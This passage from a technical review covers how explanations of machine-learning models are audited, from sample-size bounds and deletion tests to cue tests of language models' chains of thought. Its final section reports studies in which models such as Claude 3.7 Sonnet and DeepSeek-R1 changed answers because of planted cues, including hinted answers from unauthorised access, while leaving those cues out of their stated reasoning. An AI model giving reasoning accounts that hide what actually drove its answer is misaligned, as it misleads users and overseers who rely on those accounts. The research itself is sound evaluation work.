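This matters only if the regions are small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which any accurate explanation must have a tiny region. The data are spread equally over three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with one dimension per feature. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. Each explanation is a linear rule that applies inside a ball. They prove that for any point on the outer sphere, an explanation with local loss below 1/6 must use a ball that covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data.

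The reason is that a linear rule has a flat boundary, while the spheres are curved. The model gives different answers for a point on the middle sphere and the point directly above it on the outer sphere. A linear rule can get both right only if its boundary passes through the narrow gap between them. Over a wide patch of the spheres, the boundary can pass between only a few such pairs, so the rule gets one point wrong in most of them. The provider can shrink the ball until the patch is nearly flat, but the share of a sphere that a small patch covers falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

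The example is quite contrived. In 20 dimensions, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about 1/1,400,000 of the radius, and probably few real models change their answers so abruptly everywhere. The theorem shows that tiny regions can be unavoidable, but not that they are common. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that they probably are common for images. A map of the important pixels in one photograph is so specific to that photograph that they expect the linear rule it implies to work on very few others. This is plausible, but they don't measure how local the explanations are for any method in use.

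They also accept that anchors can be auditable when the data form a table with few columns, as loan application data often do. Dasgupta and colleagues report such a case from a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. One anchor with three conditions applied to 1,690 records in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for 1,655 of them. If those records are a random sample of the region, they are enough to estimate the local loss to within about 3.3 percentage points at 95% confidence.

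### The numbers in 20 and 100 dimensions

Putting the theorems together gives a sense of scale. In 20 dimensions, the three-spheres region covers at most $3^{-19}$ of the data, or about $8.6 \times 10^{-10}$. An auditor would have to sample 1.16 billion people, on average, to find one who falls in it. This $1/\lambda$ figure is only a rough guide to what an audit needs, and the lower bound proves much less. The proof in the paper's appendix gives $c_0 = 1/2592$ and $c_1 = 8$, so with a tolerance of 1% the sample that is provably too small is

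$$\frac{1}{2592 \times 0.01 \times (8.6 \times 10^{-10})^{0.92}} \approx 8.4 \text{ million}$$

| | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the data the region can cover | $8.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{-48}$ |
| Rough scaling, $1/\lambda$ | $1.2 \times 10^{9}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Sample size proved too small | $8.4 \times 10^{6}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{42}$ |
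| Sample size proved large enough | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $3 \times 10^{55}$ |

The last row uses the appendix's constants for the upper bound, with a threshold of 10% and 95% confidence. In 100 dimensions, even the smallest sample size is too large to collect. In 20 dimensions, the theorems don't settle whether checking is feasible, because a large online platform could supply more than 8.4 million decisions, and the proved bounds are more than ten orders of magnitude apart.

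The calculation is only an illustration, because the theorems concern different kinds of explanation. The lower bound is about boxes with a single answer and about models constructed to defeat the auditor, while the three-spheres result is about balls with linear rules. Neither theorem implies that auditing explanations of the three-spheres model takes 8.4 million people.

Locality is also a crude measure, since a single tiny region makes $\lambda$ tiny even if all the others are large. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, study the closely related problem of estimating the average decision in each person's region from a random sample. They show that the difficulty depends roughly on how many people one can pick so that none of them falls in another's region. A few tiny regions among large ones add little to this number, but many small, separate regions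 make it very large. Bressan and colleagues say that their results apply directly to auditing anchors and support the earlier negative finding.

### When the auditor can choose the inputs

The lower bound applies to an auditor who can't choose which applicants to check. Many testers can also submit applications they made up. If the explanation states the region it covers, they can invent applicants who fall inside it instead of waiting for them to appear.

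This changes the numbers completely. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, propose checking an anchor by sampling inside its box, and they use Hoeffding's inequality to say how accurate the check is. If $n$ random members of the region give an estimate $\hat{L}$ of the local loss $L$, then

$$P\big(|\hat{L} - L| \ge \Delta\big) \le 2e^{-2n\Delta^2}$$

An error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence corresponds to $\Delta = 0.05$ and a right-hand side of 0.05, which gives $n = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or about 738 queries. This number doesn't depend on the size of the region or the number of dimensions. Repeating the check for 738 randomly chosen applicants would take about 545,000 queries and would also give a rough estimate of the explainability loss.

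However, the queries must be random draws from the real population within the region. Suppose the bank's model approves people in the region only if they earn more than £38,000, and few real applicants there do. A tester who spreads incomes evenly between £25,000 and £40,000 will find a local loss of about 13%, when the true figure might be 2%. The problem is worse with images, since pixels filled in at random look like noise. And the original problem returns if the tester can get realistic inputs only by sampling the whole population, because finding 738 people in the 20-dimensional region would take about 860 billion draws.

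Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people without access to the model, including groups of users, can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. They see a third-party auditor with more access as the only way forward. Their theorems support this for auditors who see only a random sample of decisions. But an auditor who can choose inputs and knows what realistic ones look like may be able to check an explanation that states the region it covers with a few hundred queries, without seeing the model's weights.

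*ExpProof* (2025) proposes another kind of evidence, a cryptographic proof. A bank commits to a fixed set of weights and, without revealing them, proves to each customer that it computed the LIME explanation correctly from those weights. This stops the bank from making up an explanation, but a correctly computed LIME explanation can still have a high local loss.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider, because explanations can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways. Local loss also cannot distinguish between mechanisms that give the same outputs, such as the exclusive-or programs A and B.

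### Explanations without a region

SHAP falls outside this framework because its scores specify neither a region nor a rule to apply there. Testers more often check such scores by deleting features and watching the output. Dasgupta and colleagues propose a measure called consistency, which needs no region. Under this measure, people who get identical explanations should get identical decisions.

SHAP has perfect consistency for any model, because the shares always add up to the output minus a fixed constant. Two people with the same shares must therefore have the same output, even if the shares describe the model badly. Perfect consistency is not evidence that they describe it well.

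Consistency can also be hard to measure, because the tester needs to see the same explanation more than once, so the sample size grows with the number of distinct explanations. In one experiment the model was a decision tree with 2,048 endpoints, and each explanation was the path to one of them, so the true consistency was 1. The estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. The paper's general guarantee for that level of accuracy would require about 14 million samples, which suggests that such upper bounds can greatly overstate how many samples an audit needs in practice.

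If every explanation is different, no finite sample is large enough to measure their consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can then agree on every finite sample even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Raw SHAP values come close to this case because they rarely repeat exactly. On the income data, their measured consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the values raised the measurement to as much as 0.95, but it then applies to the rounded explanations rather than the original ones.

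Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a recipient could learn from SHAP values known to be correct. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other people that the decision alone would have allowed. If the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, with no known limit on its depth, no finite number of correct SHAP explanations rules out anything about its predictions on a finite random sample. The same SHAP values become informative if the recipient also knows a limit on the tree's depth. As with Moore's machines, this limit on complexity has to come from another source. The standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, and the paper leaves open whether many explanations together could make some models improbable.

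### When the auditor trusts the explanations

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs, if the auditor can rely on them. Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether changing one particular feature, such as the applicant's sex, ever changes a model's decision. They assume that the auditor knows the type of model and that the provider answers truthfully.

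Suppose the model is linear and the explanation is the nearest input that would get the other decision. A bank approves anyone for whom $3 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debts}$ is at least 9, in suitable units. An applicant with an income of 2 and debts of 5 scores −4. The nearest approved point has an income of 5 and debts of 3, so the changes, +3 and −2, are proportional to the weights. The applicant's sex doesn't change, so its weight must be zero. One query is therefore enough to establish that the model ignores sex for every applicant.

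Other explanations help less. In the worst case, an anchor gives the auditor of a linear model no information beyond the decision, because its box can lie entirely on one side of the decision boundary. Typical anchors did better in experiments, cutting the number of queries by more than half on the income data. For decision trees, the explanation was the path the model followed. With the largest tree trained on credit data, which had 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

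These savings depend on the provider's honesty. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation from a remote service, even one required by law, cannot rule out a dishonest provider. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor cannot detect when a provider takes all its answers from a different model.

If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check the explanations first, though this can take more queries than it saves. Checking one anchor to within 5 percentage points takes about 738 queries. The auditor could instead ignore the explanations and submit random pairs of forms that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the decision changes in at least 5% of such pairs, about 60 pairs are enough to find a change with 95% probability.

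## Perturbation tests of feature-importance explanations

If a feature attribution is right, removing a feature it scores as important should change the output a lot, and removing an unimportant one should barely change it. Researchers can measure this in many ways. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They found that there is no agreed standard among the measures and usually no known correct answer to compare an explanation with.

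### Deleting and inserting features

Two of the most common tests start from a ranking of the features. In a deletion test, the tester replaces the top-ranked features with a neutral value, a few at a time, and watches the output fall. In an insertion test, the tester starts from an entirely neutral input and puts the features back in order of rank. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write each score as an average output:

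$$V_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f\big(x \text{ with its top } q \text{ replaced}\big) \qquad V_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f\big(x \text{ with its bottom } q \text{ replaced}\big)$$

Here $Q$ is a set of fractions between 0 and 1. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

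Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 5 points for income, 3 for savings and 1 for years in the same job, and gives no points for neutral values. Replacing the features with neutral values in that order lowers the score from 9 to 4, 1 and then 0, an average of 3.5 across the four scores. The reverse order gives 9, 8, 5 and 0, an average of 5.5. Starting from neutral values and inserting the features instead gives an average of 5.5 for the right order and 3.5 for the reverse. The combined score, insertion minus deletion, is therefore 2 for the right ranking and −2 for the reverse.

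The result of a perturbation test depends on which neutral value the tester substitutes for a feature. If the tester replaces an applicant's savings with the average customer's savings, and the applicant's savings are already average, the replacement changes nothing. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of six attribution methods in which the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value.

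Some explanations can also make predictions of their own, as LIME's weighted sums do. The tester can then compare the approximating model $g$ with the original $f$ on fresh inputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

A score of 1 means that $g$ reproduces $f$ exactly. A score of 0 means that it does no better than always predicting $f$'s average output $\bar{f}$, and a negative score means that it does worse.

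### A feature the program never reads

Let $x_1$ be 1 if an applicant has a guarantor, and $x_2$ be 1 if the applicant owns a home. A bank runs the program "if $x_1$ then yes, else return $x_2$". For an applicant with both, the program returns yes because of the guarantor and never reads $x_2$.

A deletion test can't detect this. Setting only $x_1$ to 0 leaves the answer at yes, because the program then reads $x_2$, and setting only $x_2$ to 0 also leaves it at yes. The answer changes only when both are deleted, so the outputs after zero, one and two deletions are 1, 1 and 0, whichever feature the explanation ranks first.

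Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, do no better. If a missing feature counts as 0, the guarantor's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the same calculation gives home ownership the other half. Now suppose the bank swaps in the program "if $x_2$ then yes, else return $x_1$". It gives the same answer on all four forms, so every deletion score and every Shapley value stays the same, although this time the program never reads $x_1$.

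Assigning half the importance to each feature describes the behaviour fairly, since either feature would have been enough, but it is a bad description of what either program did internally.

### Features that always match

A different problem arises when two features carry the same information in real data. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant a bank has ever seen. Here are four models that agree on all of them:

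| Model | (1,1), real | (0,0), real | (1,0), $x_2$ deleted | (0,1), $x_1$ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Unlike the guarantor programs, these models compute different functions, and one deletion is enough to tell them apart. But the input after the deletion describes an applicant who doesn't exist.

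*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* gives a medical example in which one model relies on signs of disease in a chest X-ray and another relies on how staff positioned the patient. If the two features go together in every population that researchers can sample, the models make the same predictions. Data from another hospital can expose the model that relies on positioning only if the two features don't go together there. To tell the models apart, researchers need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They have to create it by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

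Results from edited inputs are hard to interpret, as Sara Hooker and colleagues pointed out in 2019. If the output changes after a deletion, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. The last row of the table shows an example. The formulas $x_1$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ give the same output whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so training on matching pairs favors neither. Yet deleting $x_2$ leaves the output of $x_1$ unchanged and triples that of $3x_1 - 2x_2$. This jump is a real property of the function, but it is of little use for explaining a decision about a real applicant.

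SHAP's designers and users have to choose whether the "expected output" accounts for correlations between features. Suppose half of applicants have both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the other half have neither, the model is just $x_1$, and the applicant being explained has both. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so if the calculation accounts for the correlation, each feature gets a share of 0.25. If it instead draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, then $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. The second result better describes what the model uses, but it relies on the model's outputs for combinations of features that no applicant has.

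### Training models to expect deletions

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy was to retrain. The tester deletes the supposedly important features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and checks how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on inputs with those features deleted, so the test inputs resemble its training data. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, the new model can use $x_2$ instead, accuracy doesn't fall, and a correct explanation naming $x_1$ looks wrong. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and the tester measures a different model from the one that made the decision.

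Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid needing a second model by preparing the original one for the test. They work with language models that learn partly by filling in masked words. Training usually masks only 12% or 15% of words, while a deletion test masks up to 100%. So when they adapt a model to a task, they leave half of each batch of texts intact and mask a random share of the words in the rest, from none to all. To test an explanation, they mask, for example, the top 10% of words, recompute the importance scores on what is left, mask the next 10%, and so on. The explanation passes if the model does worse than when they mask words at random.

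They applied this test to 16 datasets and nine methods of scoring importance. Methods that mask words generally did better than methods based on gradients. This is partly expected, because the test also masks words.

The approach still depends on masked texts being normal inputs for the model. Madsen and colleagues check this by comparing the model's activations on them with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. They acknowledge that "in-distribution" is the null hypothesis, so the check can reject it but never prove it. An outsider couldn't run the check, because it uses activations. The approach also requires the developer to have trained the model in this way. It doesn't help with the guarantor programs, because they already handled deletions correctly.

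Even with a high score, a model can reach its answer by a different route on the altered input. Zhang and McMillan showed this by searching directly for the pixel rankings with the best insertion scores. Their search beat every other method they compared on insertion, but it produced fragmented, noisy maps and could also get the network to predict the target class from an all-black image. They then looked inside. For each original image, they switched off the internal channels that most supported the prediction until its probability fell below half its original value. With those channels still off, they ran the insertion test again and computed

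$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

In the convolutional networks tested, $\rho$ was about 0.79 to 0.82, meaning that roughly four-fifths of the score remained without the channels that had supported the original prediction. Switching channels off is itself an unnatural change to the network, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the insertion test alone did not reveal the problem.

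### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid deletions in the scoring. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, they reason, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, showing the effect of each value, and add the curves up:

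$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + c_1(x_1) + \dots + c_p(x_p)$$

Apart from the constant $\alpha_0$, they fit nothing. The explanation's score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the model on unseen data.

They compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence averages the model's prediction over the data with one feature held at each value in turn. Accumulated local effects adds up small changes within narrow ranges of the feature. These are the average results over 13 real datasets and four types of model:

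| Explanation | $R^2$ | $R^2$ with curve values shuffled | $R^2$ after rescaling the curves to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| No explanation | – | – | 0.781 |

Scores collapse under shuffling, so the measure does respond to the curves' content. Some established measures did worse. The infidelity measure did not detect a shuffled explanation, and measures of complexity and sparseness gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones.

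The last row is a control in which Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's predictions at each feature value. It scored 0.781, close to SHAP and above LIME, without using any explanation. A high score therefore mostly reflects how well any sum of curves can approximate the model, and only slightly reflects the attributions.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, partial dependence gives the best possible sum of curves. SHAP was indeed slightly worse, by 0.005, on five synthetic datasets with independent features, but it was better by 0.096 on the real datasets, where features are related.

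Correct curves can also score badly. If all four forms are equally common, partial dependence scores 2/3 for each guarantor program. It scores 0 for each exclusive-or program, because neither feature in those programs has an effect on average.

### Decoys and known answers

Researchers can judge explanations more directly if they know which features should matter. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested for what they call explanatory inversion, where an explanation method works backwards from the output and assigns importance to whatever correlates with it. They trained models on data in which only two of six features affected the outcome, then at test time replaced one of the other four with a decoy that correlated with the outcome. The models had never learned to use the decoy, so a good explanation should have given it no importance.

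Their inversion score combines $R$, the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output, with $F$, a deletion-style measure of faithfulness:

$$\text{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

For SHAP on a small neural network, the decoy raised this score from 25.7% to 42.3%. On a text task where the decoy was the word "peach", it raised SHAP's score from 60.9% to 70.8% but LIME's only from 58.0% to 58.5%.

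These numbers are hard to interpret. $F$ has the same problems as deletion tests, and $R$ can give a correct explanation a bad score. In a linear model, changing a feature changes its correct attribution and the output by the same amount, so $R$ takes its worst value, 1. A simpler figure in the same study is more convincing. The similarity between SHAP's attributions and the features known to matter fell from 88.4% to 83.3% when the decoy appeared. Interpreting even this figure requires assuming that the trained models don't depend at all on the useless features.

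In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt by setting every weight by hand, whereas benchmarks such as Pando train a known rule into a model. They built 14 graph neural networks, which process a molecule by passing numbers between bonded atoms. Each network detects one small arrangement of atoms, or motif. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, so the correct explanation of a detection is the atoms in the motif.

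Each method's score is how often it rated a motif atom higher than an atom outside the motif in the same molecule, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while scaling the input from zero to its actual value, averaged 0.999, and a sampled version of Shapley values averaged 0.989. A plain gradient method averaged 0.500, but it averaged 0.972 when the network's last step used a different formula that left its yes-or-no answers unchanged.

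Matuszek and colleagues also built several networks for the same motif. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules on the original network, but in only 7.6% on a six-layer version with redundant steps, although the two networks give the same answer for every real molecule. The method distinguishes them because it evaluates them on partly scaled atoms, much as an input of 0.5 separated the two exclusive-or networks. They count the extra atoms it highlighted as errors because the answer doesn't depend on them, which is a behavioural standard. But the redundant layers do pass along signals from those atoms, so the highlighting is not entirely wrong as an account of the internal steps.

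On these networks, deletion agrees with the known answer. Let $S$ be all the motif atoms in a molecule $G$. Removing them changes the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only them leaves it at 1:

$$f(G) - f(G \setminus S) = 1 \qquad f(G) - f(S) = 0$$

No other set of atoms can score better on either measure. But the guarantor problem recurs if the molecule contains two separate copies of the motif, because either copy is enough on its own, so deleting one changes nothing.

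Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods, because hand-built networks can't show how common these failures are in trained ones. On another network they built with a more conventional design, the best method averaged only 0.788, and integrated gradients fell to 0.708.

### True of the model, true of the world

An explanation can be accurate about a model without being accurate about the subject the model was trained on. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* discusses networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained in 2021 to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted, among other things, the markers that show which side of the image is left or right. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when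 they swapped random patches of the same size. The explanations were true of the model but not of the disease, because the markers predicted it only through differences in where the images came from. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

A common check, described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), compares an attribution with the parts of an image that people have labeled as relevant. If people labeled the lungs in an X-ray but the model relies on the side markers, an attribution that correctly highlights the markers would fail this check, and one that wrongly highlights the lungs would pass.

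*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that imperfect explanations can still provide justified scientific understanding. The paper on scientific models is closer to this position than it sounds, since it also accepts that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that independent evidence about the phenomenon supports them. A deletion test cannot supply that evidence, because its results describe only the model.

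### What a changed output proves

Perturbation tests can confirm one limited claim about mechanism, that a program read a particular feature. If a deterministic program gives different outputs for two forms that differ only in $x_1$, it must have read $x_1$ on both. If it hadn't read $x_1$ on one form, it would have followed the same steps on the other and given the same output. This holds even if the altered form is unrealistic. A neural network takes in every feature regardless, so for a network the test shows only that the value of $x_1$ affected the output by some route.

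An unchanged output proves much less. The program may have ignored the feature, used it but given more weight to something else, or been set up to use it only in other cases, like home ownership in the guarantor example. If a bank says that income contributed twice as much as savings, the tester must first decide what counts as a missing income. Even if the bank's claim matched the Shapley values exactly, the match would not show how the model reached its decision.

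## Tests of what language models say about their own decisions

When a language model explains its decision in sentences, testers often add something to the prompt that is likely to sway the model, then see whether the explanation mentions it. Such an explanation has no list of feature scores to check by deleting features.

### Adding a cue

A cue test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
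2. Ask again, adding a cue that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to C.
4. Read the explanation in those cases and check whether it acknowledges the professor's remark.

The explanation is usually a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with a question that asks whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a suggestion from the user, the model works out 1 × 2 × 3 and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and answers 3. Anyone reading the second chain of thought would see an arithmetic mistake but have no reason to suspect that the suggestion influenced the answer.

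Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They suggested answers to models, or gave them worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. These cues shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of cue to exam questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when the cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training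 made models exploit the cues more, the models still acknowledged the cues less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and versions of the same six cues. The main measure was

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the cued option, with the cue acknowledged}}{\text{answers that moved to the cued option}}$$

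It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model made little difference. The kind of cue and the method of scoring mattered a lot:

| Cue | Answers that moved | Rate according to a model acting as judge | Rate with a keyword search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
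| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method accepted any explanation that contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. An explanation that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently would pass the keyword search but probably not the judge. This may be why the two methods differ so much on the professor cue.

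DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double the 39% it scored in an earlier one. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. These rates are therefore hard to compare across studies.

Users who see only the final answer see far fewer acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

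### What a missing cue proves

If a cue changed the answer, an explanation that is presented as complete but omits the cue is false. The tester has to establish that the cue changed the answer, because a model can switch to the cued option by chance. A model that guessed at random among four options on every run would appear to follow the cue about 19% of the time, since it would pick a different option on the first run with probability 3/4 and the cued option on the second with probability 1/4.

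Any change to a prompt can tip a close decision, even though Young's models were not guessing at random and Young used settings that make outputs as repeatable as possible. One of the six cues, which only reordered the options so that the target came first, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. It changed 186 answers in almost 6,000 runs. If accidental switches were equally common with the other cues, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases for the "you chose this before" cue. Leaving them out could raise that cue's acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%, but it would raise the professor cue's rate by only about five percentage points.

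*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, so it is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by accident.

Parcalabescu and Frank object instead that a model may not recognise the cue, in which case it shouldn't be expected to report it. That is a good reason not to call the model dishonest. But the explanation still omits something that changed the answer, so a reader who took it as complete would be wrong.

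Testers can also ask a model to state its rule in advance, then check whether the model follows it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models that accept images how much of a drawing must have a certain colour before they would call the object that colour. They then showed the models line drawings with 0% to 100% of the object coloured in. GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a familiar colour. In one case it set a threshold of 50% and noted that the apple was mostly white, but still answered "red".

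Nemitz and colleagues gave the same task to 173 people. Those who stated their threshold at the start put it at 60% on average, but they switched to naming the colour at about 33%. The researchers attribute this gap to a well-documented tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. Someone who sees 33% as 60% is following the rule. This doesn't explain why the models broke their stated rules, because they could estimate the coverage accurately. Without a measurement of the models' estimates, the test could not have distinguished a false rule from a true rule applied to a bad estimate.

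An explanation that does acknowledge the cue has passed a fairly weak test, because a model might mention anything odd in its prompt, whether or not it made a difference. A model might also acknowledge some influences and not others. Young describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each test of this kind covers only one task or shortcut.

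If a cue doesn't change the model's answer, the test gives no result. In Young's study, the written cues changed about a third of answers. That proportion should fall as models get better at resisting cues, even if their explanations don't improve.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank's main argument is that tests looking only at outputs measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. In these tests, the tester designs some inputs and checks whether the resulting outputs agree with each other, without comparing the explanation with the model's internal steps. A model's answers and explanations could agree even if the model produced them by different processes, possibly with no shared weights.

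Suppose a bank uses one program to decide on loans and a second to explain the decisions, and it trained the second only on records of past applications and decisions. If the second program learned those records well, its explanations will predict decisions on new applications and mention whatever affects them. But it has no access to the first program's steps, so it could not report whether that program checks income or debts first. A single model's explanations can have a similar flaw. When Claude explains how it adds two numbers, the method it describes gives the right sums but doesn't match what researchers found inside the model.

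Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave different results for the same models and data, so passing one is a poor guide to whether an explanation would pass another. The disagreement doesn't prove that all the tests miss the models' inner workings, because sound tests of different situations could also disagree.

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and then compares the two sets of contributions. They argue that these must be similar if the explanation is faithful, but they still classify CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The similarity requirement seems too strong. If an explanation truthfully states that an applicant's postcode made no difference, the postcode contributed to the explanation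 but not to the answer.

Consistency can still be evidence about mechanism if a model without access to its own reasons would probably fail the test. Suppose a model that reports its real reasons passes 90% of the time. If a model that merely writes plausible reasons passes 85% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of real reporting by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If the second model passes only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.

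Many tests use decisions whose reasons are fairly easy to guess. Anyone asked to explain a loan refusal would guess low income, so a correct mention of income is weak evidence that the model used information about its own workings. A correct report of a strange rule that nobody would guess from the question is much stronger evidence.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models directly for self-consistency, including consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. A developer can achieve this by changing either one to fit the other. Such training could make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour. But a model that had only learned an accurate description of its habits would then pass the tests too. Passing would therefore be weaker evidence of grounding, which requires the same internal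 state to cause both the behaviour and the report.

### Do explanations improve predictions?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the best case for models' explanations of themselves. They measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, instead of looking for omissions.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, and then reads about a similar patient who might, for example, be older. It predicts what the first model will decide about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

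$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations removed. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse overall.

The same 30% could come from very different sets of explanations. In 100 cases, one set might correct six wrong predictions and introduce no new errors, while another might correct ten and turn four right predictions into wrong ones.

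The choice of new inputs matters as much here as in deletion tests. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by pairing real records that differ in at most two features, except in one dataset of moral dilemmas, which they processed separately. They collected 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors.

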